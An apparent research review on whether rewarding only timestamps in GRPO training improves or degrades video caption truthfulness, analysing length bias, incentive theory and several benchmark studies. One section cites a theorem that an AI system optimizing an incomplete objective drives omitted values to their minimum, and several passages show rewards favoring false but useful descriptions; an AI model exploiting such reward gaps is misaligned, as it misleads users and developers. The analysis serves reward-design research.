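Experiments with random rewards suggest what such noise does. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained mathematics models on rewards decided by a coin flip. Their main model's outputs became steadily less varied with the usual clipping and more varied without it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that random rewards also reduced variety in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. It attributes the loss to the limit on upward changes in probability, since the limit on downward changes has the opposite effect.

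If captions behave the same way, the model will increasingly write whichever description it was already most likely to write, which is an improvement when that description is true. Chen and colleagues argue that such concentration can help a strong model on easy problems, where its usual answers are right, but can entrench mistakes on hard ones. When they trained a weaker model on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated without meaningful improvement. However, their rewards were unrelated to any part of the output, whereas a timestamp reward does teach the model about intervals.

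Training on timestamps can also change the descriptions. The updates from the description's tokens cancel out on average, but the timestamp tokens still get a consistent push, which changes weights that also produce the descriptions. The formula doesn't determine whether the descriptions get better or worse as a result.

Better timestamps can also raise the share of true descriptions, even if training doesn't change how the model describes a given interval. Suppose 80 percent of its descriptions are true after a good interval and 50 percent after a poor one. If training raises the share of good intervals from 40 to 90 percent, the share of true descriptions rises from 62 to 77 percent. This would fit Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that inaccurate timestamps cause some unfaithful descriptions.

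The drift penalty, by contrast, keeps the policy close to the reference model, which is the model before training. The KL divergence for a complete output is the divergence for the timestamps plus the average divergence for the words given the timestamps. Changing how the words are chosen increases the second part and earns no reward, so the best policy chooses words, given the timestamps, exactly as the reference model does. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO with this penalty raises the probability of success above the reference model's, but success here would mean accurate timestamps, whether or not the descriptions are true.

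### How output length breaks the cancellation

The original GRPO formula divides each output's update by the output's length in tokens. The multiplier on a description's words is then the advantage divided by a length that depends on those same words, so the updates no longer cancel out.

Suppose the model has written a good interval, with an advantage of +1.34, and is equally likely to add a short description, bringing the total to 20 tokens, or a long one, bringing it to 40. At the first word where the descriptions differ, sampling the short one moves the log-odds toward it in proportion to 1.34 × 0.5 / 20, or 0.034. Sampling the long one moves them back by only 0.017. On average, the short description gains 0.008 per sample. After a poor interval, with an advantage of −1.34, the signs reverse, so the long description gains.

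A timestamp reward could therefore teach the model to describe well-timed events briefly and badly timed events at length. The brief descriptions would leave more out, and the long ones would have more room for false statements about the events the model had the most trouble finding. The shortening and lengthening might partly offset each other, because the same weights produce both kinds of description.

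Experiments outside video support the length effect. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With standard GRPO, the outputs kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. A version called Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by length and by standard deviation, prevented this growth and made incorrect answers on test problems much shorter. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also reports that a related fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it trained on incorrect responses as well as correct ones.

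You can't always tell from a published formula whether a model had this bias in training. The formula for PPO, an older algorithm, doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations and found that all five do.

### When the words come first

In most of the grounding recipes, and in one of VidChain's two orders, the words come before the timestamps and can affect them. Averaged over many samples, the credit a description gets depends on how much better or worse the intervals that follow it are than those that follow other descriptions of the same video.

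Under one condition, this favors the truth. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, consider a reward that checks only the final answer. Let α be the chance of a correct answer after correct reasoning, and β the chance after incorrect reasoning. If correct reasoning has probability p and the group is large, its expected advantage is

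(1 − p) × (α − β) / σ,

and that of incorrect reasoning is −p × (α − β) / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is greater than β and the rewards vary, GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely without ever checking it.

Wen and colleagues also tested the idea on mathematics. They used a judge model to check the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the model was more likely to produce at least one solution with both correct reasoning and a correct answer, whether it had one attempt or 1,024.

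The assumption that α exceeds β is plausible in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong number. It is less plausible for intervals, because a model can find an event without describing it correctly. Suppose the reward is 1 for an IoU above some threshold and 0 otherwise, and the model is equally likely to begin with any of three descriptions.

| Description | True? | Chance of a good interval | Expected advantage |
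|---|---|---|---|
| She slices a tomato. | Yes | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| She slices a carrot. | No | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| She stands at the counter. | Yes | 0.3 | −0.4 |

"Slices" helps the model find the right seconds, and the name of the vegetable makes no difference. The true descriptions lead to a good interval 45 percent of the time on average, and the false one does so 60 percent of the time. So α is less than β, and training favors the false description over the true ones as a group. If the false description had been "She washes a plate", it would probably have led to worse intervals, and training would have made it less likely instead.

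The reward therefore favors words that help locate the event. It should discourage gross errors about the action, but not errors about details that don't affect the search. It also gives no credit for completeness. For example, the color of the cutting board is worth mentioning to a user but doesn't help locate the slicing.

Lucky guesses add noise to this credit. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, calculate that the only correct output in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, even if it was a guess. With a timestamp reward, guessing is easiest when the event fills most of the video. If an event covers 80 percent of the video, a model that answers with the video's full length gets an IoU of 0.8, and GRPO may then strongly reinforce whatever reasoning preceded that answer.

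### Several events in one output

Dense captioning mixes the two cases. If the model writes an interval and then a description for each event in turn, the description of the washing comes after the washing interval but before the intervals for slicing and frying. Its words can affect those two later intervals but can't improve the one they describe.

OpenAI's tutorial shows that rewards from before an action have no bearing on how good the action was and only add noise that averages to zero. If we set aside the division by the standard deviation, which mixes all the rewards together, the washing description earns systematic credit only for its effect on later intervals. The last description in the output earns no systematic credit because no intervals follow it.

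Rewarding only timestamps can still favor accurate descriptions. If a video shows a woman washing, slicing and frying a tomato, a model that begins by describing a man filling a kettle may go on to look for toast and tea, miss the boundaries of the slicing and frying, and lose reward. Training would make that opening less likely. But "A woman rinses a carrot before slicing it" prepares the model for the next event just as well as the same sentence about a tomato. Both versions also mention the slicing too early, in the description of the washing. If this reasoning is right, early descriptions should increasingly contain clues to what comes next, and the last description should change least because no event follows it.

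### Two formal results on incomplete incentives

Economists have studied a similar problem in pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) use the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores. The scores measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher may neglect those.

In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. Each task benefits the employer, total effort has a rising cost to the worker, and pay is a fixed sum plus an amount proportional to measured performance. For one measured and one unmeasured task, both of which get some effort, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

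B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂,

if the measurement is exact. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as effort on it increases. With noisy measurement and a worker who dislikes risk, the formula also has a denominator that reduces the rate.

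The sign of C₁₂ matters most. Suppose both benefits are 1 and C₂₂ is 2. The best rate is 0.5 if the tasks compete (C₁₂ = 1) and 1.5 if work on one makes the other easier (C₁₂ = −1). In the second case, the employer should reward the measured task more strongly than its own benefit would justify.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that an employer should pay a fixed wage in the extreme case where the tasks draw on one pool of attention, the unmeasured task is essential, and the worker will put in some effort without a bonus. Any bonus would then draw all the attention to the measured task. The equivalent here would be to stop after supervised fine-tuning, with no timestamp reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easy to measure and the other the rest. Mun and colleagues similarly used separate networks to find events and to describe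 them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a harsher conclusion in a model of an AI system with an incomplete objective. The state of the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Each attribute has a minimum, and a constraint limits how much of everything is possible at once. The system's objective includes only some of the attributes. They prove that if the state settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could lower it a little and use the room this creates to raise an included one.

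Their main theorem applies when changing the world far enough in any direction eventually leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. In that case, if an attribute left out of the objective can fall low enough, optimizing the objective will eventually bring total utility below any level you choose. In their example, a recommendation system has to balance advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. When the objective includes only the first two, total utility rises at first but later falls below where it started.

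Here the included attribute would be timestamp accuracy, and the omitted ones would be the truth and completeness of the descriptions. But the proof works only if worsening a description frees something that can improve a timestamp. When the description comes last, replacing "tomato" with "carrot" frees nothing, so the average push in the earlier calculation was zero rather than negative.

The scarce resource could be output length, but timestamps take up only 0.7 percent of the tokens in the task of Yao and colleagues, so shortening the captions would free far more room than the timestamps could use. Length matters more when the model reasons first, because describing the color of the board leaves less room to search for the boundary. The scarce resource could also be the network's capacity. Finding a boundary depends on changes between frames, while naming an object can depend on detail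 within a frame, and training might shift the model's processing from detail to changes. But neither resource has to be scarce. A model that is far from its limits could improve at both tasks, and neither result rules that out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify conditions under which optimization is safe. If the system keeps the omitted attributes constant, every gain on a suitable objective is a real gain. The drift penalty roughly approximates this, since it discourages changes to the wording but doesn't forbid them. Repeatedly revising the objective also works in their model, if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. A developer could similarly check captions during training and, if they get worse, stop or add a text reward.

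### The case for shared perception

Learning to locate events and learning to describe them may help each other rather than compete. To report that the slicing runs from 12 to 22 seconds, a model has to detect when the knife starts and stops cutting, and it has to recognize the same action to write "She slices the tomato". If both outputs draw on the same internal representation of the video, every update that improves this representation for the timestamps also gives the model better information for the captions. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, C₁₂ would then be negative, and a strong timestamp reward would be the right choice even for a developer who cared only about the descriptions.

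Training on timestamps may even teach perception better than training on captions. A model can guess a plausible caption from common sequences of actions, because people who wash a tomato often slice it next, but it can't guess the exact second that way. Supervised training on captions rewards the plausible guess whenever it matches the annotator's sentence, while an IoU reward is high only if the interval fits this video. Cheng and colleagues list relying on language instead of the video as one cause of unfaithful captions, so a reward that language alone can't earn addresses that cause directly.

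This argument is compatible with the zero average push on the description's words, because the improvement would come through the timestamp tokens, whose training changes weights that the description also uses. The MUSEG model's gain in caption similarity is consistent with shared perception, but it doesn't show that the captions became more accurate.

The argument from shared perception is weaker for details that don't mark the start or end of an event. A model can find the moment the knife starts moving without identifying what is under it. The timestamp reward also doesn't train the model to put what it perceives into words, so a model could detect the tomato and still write "carrot" because earlier training made that word more likely. The argument is therefore strongest for actions and their order, and weakest for colors, numbers and the identity of objects.

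### What an experiment should find

The arguments make different predictions for a model trained by reinforcement learning on timestamps alone.

| Argument | Predicted change in the descriptions | Where it should be clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes on later words cancel | No consistent change in truth for a given interval, but less varied wording | Differences between repeated runs |
| Earlier words earn credit for locating | More clues to the timing, with no gain in irrelevant details | Text before a timestamp, and not the last description |
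| Division by length | Shorter text after good intervals and longer text after poor ones | Training with standard GRPO, and not Dr. GRPO |
| Locating and describing compete | More errors or omissions as the intervals improve | Late in training, or under a tight limit on length |
| Locating and describing share perception | Fewer errors as the intervals improve | Actions and their order |

More than one of these predictions could be true of the same model. Shared perception might correct the verbs while the nouns stay as unreliable as before, and a single caption score would not show the difference. An experiment would therefore need to count hallucinations and omissions separately, and preferably also distinguish errors about actions from errors about objects.

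A test would also need to separate better perception from better timing. If captions improve only because the trained model describes the right seconds, its advantage should disappear when both it and the original model are given the annotated interval to describe. If perception has improved, the trained model should still do better. A second comparison, with random rewards in place of IoU, would show how much of any change comes from the training process itself rather than the timestamps.

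## Experiments that switch the text reward on and off

A developer can test what a timestamp reward does to descriptions by training two copies of one model, rewarding the timestamps in both and the text in only one, and comparing the captions. Yao and colleagues ran nearly this experiment with TimeChat-Captioner, and training without the text reward left the captions about as good as before. In a study of a method called CycleGRPO, a copy of a model trained only to find intervals wrote captions with about twice as many correct details as the base model's, but also more wrong ones.

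### A dense captioner with and without a caption reward

TimeChat-Captioner has 7 billion parameters and starts from Qwen2.5-Omni, an existing model that processes video and sound together. Yao and colleagues train it to divide a video into consecutive scenes and describe each one under six headings: events, background, camera, shot editing, dialogue and sound. Each description begins with the scene's start and end times.

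In the supervised stage, the model imitated 40,000 examples that Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model, had written. The GRPO stage was much shorter, with one pass over 2,000 examples and eight sampled outputs for each. The reward was a weighted sum of four parts:

- **Format (weight 0.5):** 1 if a program can read the output as a list of timed captions, and 0 otherwise.
- **Length (0.5):** a score that discourages very long outputs, which tend to contain hallucinations or repeat themselves without ending.
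- **Timestamps (1.0):** the F1 of the predicted scenes, averaged over the usual four IoU thresholds.
- **Captions (1.0):** SodaM, the metric that Yao and colleagues also use to evaluate the finished model.

SodaM takes four steps to compute.

1. A program pairs predicted scenes with annotated ones in order, using only their temporal IoU.
2. If several predicted scenes belong to one annotated scene, the program joins their captions and extends the interval to cover them all.
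3. A judge model receives the caption and a list of key points from the annotation, and marks the points that the caption covers. The pair's score is the share covered.
4. The program combines the scores of all pairs into an F1.

The timestamps therefore affect SodaM only by determining which captions the judge compares with which annotations. Suppose the key points for the slicing scene are that a woman is present, that she slices a tomato and that she uses a wooden board. The caption "A woman slices a tomato while a dog barks" covers two of the three and scores 0.67. Including the dog doesn't change the score, even if there is no dog in the video, because the judge's instructions contain nothing about false additions. An error that replaces a key point, such as "carrot" for "tomato", does lower the score.

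Despite this gap, SodaM matches people's preferences better than the older metrics do. Three experts compared pairs of outputs from five systems. With Gemini-2.5-Flash as the judge, SodaM matched 77.9 percent of their 122 clear preferences, compared with 60.7 percent for SODA_c, 55.7 percent for METEOR and 47.5 percent for CIDEr.

Yao and colleagues then ran the GRPO stage with and without the caption part of the reward.

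| Training | SodaM | Daily-Omni | Timestamp F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 32.6 | 50.7 | 62.4 |
| GRPO without the caption reward | 32.5 | 50.4 | Not reported |
| GRPO with all four rewards | 35.0 | 52.8 | 61.2 |

Daily-Omni is a set of questions about videos with sound. Here Gemini-2.5-Pro answers them from the model's caption alone, so the score falls if the caption leaves out the answer or gives a false one. Daily-Omni wasn't part of the reward, so it's a useful check on SodaM.

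The run without the caption reward used a hybrid reward, since it scored the text only for format and length. The two caption scores fell by 0.1 and 0.3 points, which is too small a change to interpret. In a separate test, raising the weight of the caption reward from 1.0 to 1.5 was meant to favor the captions, but it lowered SodaM by 0.4 points, more than either drop in the first run. The small changes in caption scores without the caption reward fit the prediction that updates to words after a timestamp cancel out on average.

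Adding the caption reward raised SodaM by 2.5 points and Daily-Omni by 2.4. The gain doesn't depend on one judge, since gains over supervised fine-tuning were 2.9 to 4.3 points with three other judge models. Its size is less certain, because the scores for the six headings rose by 3.5 to 12.9 points between supervised fine-tuning and the full reward, while the overall score rose by only 2.4. Yao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

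The missing timestamp score is the main weakness of this experiment. Yao and colleagues turned to GRPO partly because timestamps make up so few of the tokens that supervised training gives them little weight. Yet with all four rewards, timestamp F1 fell from 62.4 to 61.2 and mean IoU from 70.8 to 69.6. If the run without the caption reward also failed to improve the timestamps, its captions could not have benefited from better timing. We would then know that the timestamp reward was ineffective, but not whether learning to time events improves descriptions.

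The experiment also can't rule out a change in hallucinations. Captions with more invented details could get the same SodaM score, although a large increase in them would probably have lowered the Daily-Omni score.

Some developers deliberately reward only timestamps in models that also write descriptions. *ARC-Chapter* (2025) describes a model that divides hour-long videos into chapters and writes titles and descriptions for them. Its developers had a metric that covered both timing and text, but for GRPO training on 90,000 videos, they removed the text-similarity part to focus on chapter boundaries.

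### Describing an interval and finding it again

In *Generalized CycleGRPO for Fine-Grained Multimodal Understanding and Grounding*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe a given video interval and to find an interval from its description. The method extends *Actor as Its Own Critic* (2026), which did the same with regions of still images. For video, one round works as follows.

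1. The model receives a video and an interval, such as 12 to 22 seconds, and writes four descriptions of what happens there.
2. A program removes any timestamps from the descriptions, so that the model can't simply copy the answer in the next step. The reward also penalizes descriptions that contained them.
3. The same model receives the full video and one of the descriptions, and predicts the interval. It does this four times for each description.
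4. Each predicted interval earns a reward based on its IoU with the original interval. Each description earns a reward based on the average IoU of its four predictions.
5. GRPO compares the four descriptions with one another. It separately compares the four intervals predicted from each description.

In the cooking clip, "She slices a tomato" might lead to predictions with IoUs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, for an average of 0.8. "A woman is in the kitchen" fits the full 50 seconds, and a prediction of 0 to 50 seconds has an IoU of 0.2. Training would therefore favor the more specific description without needing a reference caption or judge model.

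This gives the description its own reward, but the program still compares only intervals. "She slices a carrot" could also lead back to the same ten seconds and earn 0.8. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a caption can lead back to its interval and still be incomplete or contain unsupported details.

They test the captions on DOVE (Distinctive Occurrence-level Video-caption Evaluation), a benchmark of 180 videos in which the same kind of event happens two to five times. The videos contain 530 marked intervals in total. The median video lasts 101 seconds and the median interval 7 seconds. Gemini 3 Pro generated candidate facts about each interval, and human reviewers corrected them over several rounds. The benchmark has 1,223 multiple-choice questions: 469 about what happens before or after an action, 420 about how a person or object changes, and 334 about the visible result.

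The model under test gets frames from the full video and the start and end of one interval, then writes a caption for that interval without being given the questions. For each question, a text-only judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the caption and decides whether it supports the right answer, supports a wrong answer, or doesn't contain enough information.

Suppose a longer video shows the woman slicing two tomatoes at different times, and the question asked is where she puts the slices of the first one. The correct answer is in a frying pan.

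| Caption | Verdict |
|---|---|
| She slices a tomato and tips the slices into a pan. | Right |
| She slices a tomato and arranges the slices on a plate. | Wrong |
| She slices a tomato. | Not mentioned |

If the second tomato went on a plate, the wrong caption describes something that happened at another time. So DOVE's wrong answers can include misplaced details as well as invented ones.

DOVE supplies the annotated interval, so a model can't score better just by choosing better seconds to describe. It could still improve by getting better at matching frames to the timestamps in the prompt, without recognizing more in each frame.

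### More right details and more wrong ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared three ways of training Qwen3-VL, a released 4-billion-parameter model, on the same videos. In captioning-only training, the model described an interval and was rewarded for agreement with a reference caption. In localization-only training, it received a reference caption and was rewarded for finding the matching interval. The third run used the full cycle.

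The paper reports the percentages of right and unmentioned answers but not of wrong ones. The table below adds two columns to the paper's results. One gives the percentage of wrong answers, which is 100 minus those two figures. The other, the last column, divides the right answers by the sum of right and wrong ones. Mean IoU measures grounding on the Charades-STA videos.

| Training | Mean IoU | Right | Not mentioned | Wrong | Right as a share of stated answers |
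|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.6 | 14.7 | 75.1 | 10.2 | 59 |
| Captioning only | 49.0 | 17.0 | 74.9 | 8.1 | 68 |
| Localization only | 51.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 17.8 | 62 |
| Full cycle | 51.9 | 33.4 | 50.7 | 15.9 | 68 |

The localization-only model improved most clearly at localization, where mean IoU rose by 5.6 points. Its captions also supported the right answer to more of the 1,223 questions, about 358 compared with about 180 for the base model. However, they supported a wrong answer more often too, on about 218 questions compared with about 125.

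The captions had become more informative, but not clearly more reliable. The share of stated answers that were right rose from 59 to 62 percent. If we treat the questions as independent, the standard error of this difference is about 3.5 points, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Questions about the same video are related, which makes the true uncertainty larger.

After localization training, the model's captions addressed more of the questions, at roughly the same accuracy. The number of correct details nearly doubled, and wrong answers rose by 7.6 per 100 questions. Counting only the correct details would make the captions look almost twice as good, while counting only the errors would make them look worse.

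After captioning-only training, by contrast, the model left almost as many questions unanswered as the base model did, but more of the answers it gave were right. Rewarding agreement with reference captions seems to have made the captions more accurate without making them cover more.

The model trained on the full cycle gave the most correct answers, and fewer wrong ones than the model trained only on localization. About 68 percent of the answers it gave were correct, the same share as for the model trained only on captioning, but it answered about twice as many questions. Rewarding descriptions for leading back to their intervals therefore seems to have improved accuracy, even though the reward didn't check the descriptions directly.

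Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 180 videos to check the full cycle's gain over the base model. The 95 percent interval for the increase in correct answers was 15.9 to 21.5 points, so the gain isn't a sampling accident. They give no such interval for localization-only training.

Localization-only training raised the score for all three kinds of question: from 12.6 to 25.8 percent for order, from 17.1 to 33.3 percent for changes of state, and from 14.7 to 29.0 percent for outcomes. If locating and describing events rely on the same perception, the gains should be largest for actions and their order. DOVE can't show whether the gains are smaller for other details, because its questions exclude anything visible in a single frame. A model could therefore score well on DOVE and still misidentify objects.

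### How much the warm-up may explain

The comparison with the base model has a serious problem because it may mix the effect of reinforcement learning with that of an earlier supervised warm-up. According to the paper, the reinforcement learning runs all started from a copy of Qwen3-VL that had already been trained to imitate examples of both describing intervals and finding them, using the half of the videos that the later runs didn't use. The first row of the table may show the model before this warm-up, and there is no row for the warm-up alone.

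The paper is inconsistent about this row, which is labeled only "Qwen3-VL". In one passage, the starting point is Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, the released model. In another, about a table with the same DOVE scores, it is the warmed-up version. The paper's grounding scores for the larger Qwen3-VL-8B are within 0.1 points of those in *DTP-OPSD* (2026), a separate grounding study. This suggests that the paper's Qwen3-VL rows are released models without the warm-up.

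A second ablation gives more reason to ask this question. The model still completes the full cycle of writing descriptions and then searching for them, but the ablation rewards only one of the two steps. The figures for wrong answers and shares are again calculated by subtraction and division.

| Rewarded step | Right | Not mentioned | Wrong | Right as a share of stated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
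| Descriptions only | 30.0 | 53.0 | 17.0 | 64 |
| Intervals only | 29.7 | 52.9 | 17.4 | 63 |
| Both | 33.4 | 50.7 | 15.9 | 68 |

The two single-reward runs have almost identical DOVE scores, even though they trained on different outputs. They also nearly match the localization-only run in the previous table, which had 29.3 percent right and 52.9 percent not mentioned. One explanation is that the warm-up had already brought the model to about 30 percent right and none of these rewards changed its captions much. If so, captioning-only training lowered the figure to 17 percent, perhaps because its reward favored captions as brief as the references.

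The other explanation is that the warm-up did little and learning to search for events doubled the number of right answers. A DOVE score for the warmed-up model would show which explanation is right.

The two single-task runs can be compared without the first row, since both started from the same warmed-up model and used the same videos. Localization-only training ended with 12.3 points more right answers than captioning-only training, and 9.7 points more wrong ones. So training on intervals alone produced fuller captions than training on captions did, but a lower share of the answers in those captions was right.

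The judge never receives the video, which also limits what we can conclude about hybrid rewards. Its verdicts are still informative because the correct answers come from human reviewers who watched the video, but false statements on subjects outside the questions don't count. A model that wrote longer captions could have added many such statements.

Second, the localization-only model wrote no captions during reinforcement learning. It was given a sentence and returned an interval, so GRPO had no description to make more or less likely. In the run that rewarded only intervals within the cycle, the model did write descriptions, but GRPO didn't train on them. These runs are good tests of whether learning to locate events changes a model's descriptions through shared weights, but they don't test what happens when a reward for timestamps also reinforces the false descriptions that accompany them.

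Rewarding descriptions can also improve grounding. Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the second ablation on Charades with OMTG, a model already trained to find every interval matching a query. Mean IoU rose from 50.5 to 51.4 percent when they rewarded only descriptions, to 51.0 with only intervals, and to 51.8 with both. The differences are small, but rewarding only intervals did not improve grounding more than rewarding only descriptions.

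### Released grounding models on DOVE

DOVE also scores models that other groups trained. Its summary score, Temporal Evidence Coverage, is the average of the percentages of correct answers for order, state and outcome.

| Model | Temporal Evidence Coverage | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| OMTG | 0.7 | 98.8 |
| Time-R1 | 2.6 | 94.8 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 3.3 | 93.9 |
| TimeLens | 4.5 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 14.8 | 75.1 |
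| GPT-5.6-sol | 17.3 | 71.1 |

The first four models were all trained for grounding, and their captions answer almost none of the questions. The contrast is sharpest for OMTG, which locates events on Charades better than Qwen3-VL, with a mean IoU of 50.5 percent against 45.6, but whose captions leave 98.8 percent of the questions unanswered. These results alone don't show that grounding training made the models worse at describing what they find.

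The scores don't support that conclusion, because the models differ in more than grounding training. TimeLens started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model than Qwen3-VL. In *TimeLens* (2025), grounding training raised that model's mean IoU from 39.3 to 48.8 percent on a corrected version of the Charades annotations. DOVE has no score for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so we can't tell whether its captions were already this sparse before the training.

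General-purpose models can score just as low. InternVL3 scores 2.4 percent and Video-LLaMA3 only 1.0 percent. Even GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger proprietary model, leaves 71 percent of the questions unanswered. A low DOVE score may mean only that a model writes short captions unless prompted to write longer ones.

The low scores mostly reflect information the captions leave out, rather than errors in them. By subtraction, about 2.6 percent of answers are wrong for Time-R1, 4.8 percent for TimeLens and 0.5 percent for OMTG.

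### Why the two studies disagree

Learning to locate events may have made Qwen3-VL's captions much fuller in the CycleGRPO study, but the timestamp reward left TimeChat-Captioner's captions unchanged. These results may barely conflict if the warm-up caused most of Qwen3-VL's gain. If localization training caused most of it, several differences between the experiments could explain why the results diverge.

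The most basic question is whether the timestamps improved at all. Localization-only training came with a clear gain in mean IoU, whereas TimeChat-Captioner's timestamps got slightly worse under the full reward, and we have no score for them without the caption reward. Training can improve captions through shared perception only if it improves that perception.

The two tasks also require different skills. To find "She slices a tomato" in a video, a model has to connect the words with what happens in the frames. The reference caption is accurate, and the reward depends on how well the model uses it. When dividing a video into scenes, a model can often rely on cuts, changes of setting or changes in the sound, so it could improve without learning anything new about the people and objects in each scene.

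The updates also affect different tokens. When Qwen3-VL was trained on localization, its target output was an interval, so the updates went to the prediction that the reward measured. TimeChat-Captioner's outputs were almost entirely captions, and GRPO applied the same advantage to them as to the timestamps. The caption updates should average out to zero, but over only 2,000 examples, compared with 18,742 in the localization runs, they may have added enough noise to obscure the training signal for timing.

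TimeChat-Captioner also had less room to improve by writing more, because its supervised training had just taught it to produce long captions, averaging 877 words per video. Qwen3-VL's captions left three quarters of DOVE's questions unanswered. Localization training may have led Qwen3-VL to include details that it could already recognize but usually left out.

Finally, SodaM covers camera work, dialogue and sound, which may gain little from better event timing, while DOVE covers only changes over time, which matter for finding an event's boundaries. The overall SodaM score could have stayed the same if the timestamp reward had improved TimeChat-Captioner's descriptions of actions but worsened those of camera work. Yao and colleagues don't give separate scores for the six headings in that run.

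### Rewards that combine timing with content

In *AVTime*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make another comparison in which the timestamp reward itself depends on the words. They train a 30-billion-parameter dense captioner with a method related to GRPO, starting each run from the same fine-tuned model.

Their localization reward first uses a judge model to pick out the predicted captions that describe each annotated event. A program then computes the IoU between the event's annotated interval and the combined intervals of those captions. If no caption describes the event, the score is 0. In the earlier cooking example, the true captions about the tomato would still score 0.74, but the false ones about a kettle, toast and tea would score 0 despite having the same timestamps.

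Their description reward works in the opposite direction, starting from a set of moments in the video. For each moment, a judge compares the predicted captions that cover it with its reference captions.

| Reward | Visual content | Visual timing | Mean of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, supervised fine-tuning only | – | – | 27.4 |
| Descriptions | 41.2 | 16.2 | 31.1 |
| Localization | 38.1 | 17.6 | 30.8 |
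| Both | 44.3 | 19.1 | 34.4 |

The six scores cover content, timing and the order of events, each for sound and for vision. Adding the description reward to the localization reward raised the visual content score by 6.2 points and the visual timing score by 1.5. So a text reward doesn't have to reduce timing accuracy, even though TimeChat-Captioner's timestamp F1 dropped slightly with one.

A caption with the wrong content would have lost the localization reward, so the gain from that reward alone isn't evidence that checking only timestamps improves captions. The content and timing scores, like SodaM, closely resemble the rewards, which favors the models trained on those rewards.

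In *ARC-Hunyuan-Video-7B*, Ge, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on checkable tasks prepares a model to write better summaries. Their model processes short videos from platforms such as TikTok. In a pilot experiment, a judge model compared their model's summaries of 140 videos with human summaries and scored the model's summaries from 1 to 10.

| Training | Summary score |
|---|---|
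| Pretrained model | 6.42 |
| Direct preference optimization, with human summaries preferred to the model's own | 6.50 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human summaries | 6.67 |
| GRPO on checkable tasks, then fine-tuning on human summaries | 6.99 |

The checkable tasks were multiple-choice questions and temporal grounding. In the full training run that followed the pilot, a multiple-choice answer earned 1 if correct and 0 if not, and a predicted interval earned its IoU with the reference interval. Ge and colleagues conclude that the two tasks made the model better able to learn from the human summaries, as it learned about content from the questions and gained a sense of time from grounding.

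The pilot gives some support to the idea that training with checkable rewards can improve descriptions, but the effect is small. Fine-tuning alone gained 0.25 points, which Ge and colleagues describe as not significant, and the GRPO stage added another 0.32. With only 140 videos, that additional gain could also be partly chance.

It's also unclear how much grounding contributed. The multiple-choice questions covered spatial details, the timeline, the creator's intent and the reasons for events, so answering them correctly often required the kind of content that belongs in a summary. Ge and colleagues didn't try grounding without the questions. They also didn't score the model between GRPO and the final fine-tuning, which would have shown whether its summaries had improved before it trained on human examples.

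*VersaVid-R1* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the captions of VideoChat-R1, whose final version was trained on checkable tasks without a caption reward. On DREAM-1K, VideoChat-R1 had a precision of 37.9 percent and a recall of 28.2 percent. VideoChat-R1 reasons before it answers, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from, scored higher on both measures when prompted to do the same, with a precision of 39.4 percent and a recall of 30.5 percent. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered directly, its precision was 34.0 percent and its recall 28.3 percent, so the training appears to improve precision only in comparison with direct answers.

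## Rewards that check what the description says

Rewards that check the content of captions can make them more accurate or more complete, but two recent designs each improved one and somewhat worsened the other. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CuRe, a reward that checks each claim in a caption against the video. CuRe raised precision on DREAM-1K from 31.4 to 48.2 percent, while recall fell from 38.8 to 36.3. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) rewards captions that help a text-only model answer questions about the video. On that paper's version of DREAM-1K, recall rose from 33.4 to 45.4 percent and precision fell from 89.4 to 82.3. The two papers use different references and matching rules, so only the directions of change are comparable.

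### One false detail, three checks

Suppose a model describes the cooking clip like this: "A woman slices a tomato on a glass board. She fries the slices in a pan." The board in the clip is wooden, and the caption leaves out the washing.

A holistic judge is a model that gives the whole caption a single score. It might give this one 8 out of 10 for being fluent and mostly right. A caption with the correct board and clumsier prose could also get an 8. If the judge misses the error about the board, the false detail could even raise the score by making the caption sound more specific.

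A claim check splits the caption into single claims. This caption makes four: the woman slices a tomato, the board is glass, she fries the slices, and the slices are in a pan. The video supports three of them, so precision is 3/4. If a reference caption contains five claims and these three match, recall is 3/5. CuRe weights precision by 0.7 and recall by 0.3, so the reward is 0.71.

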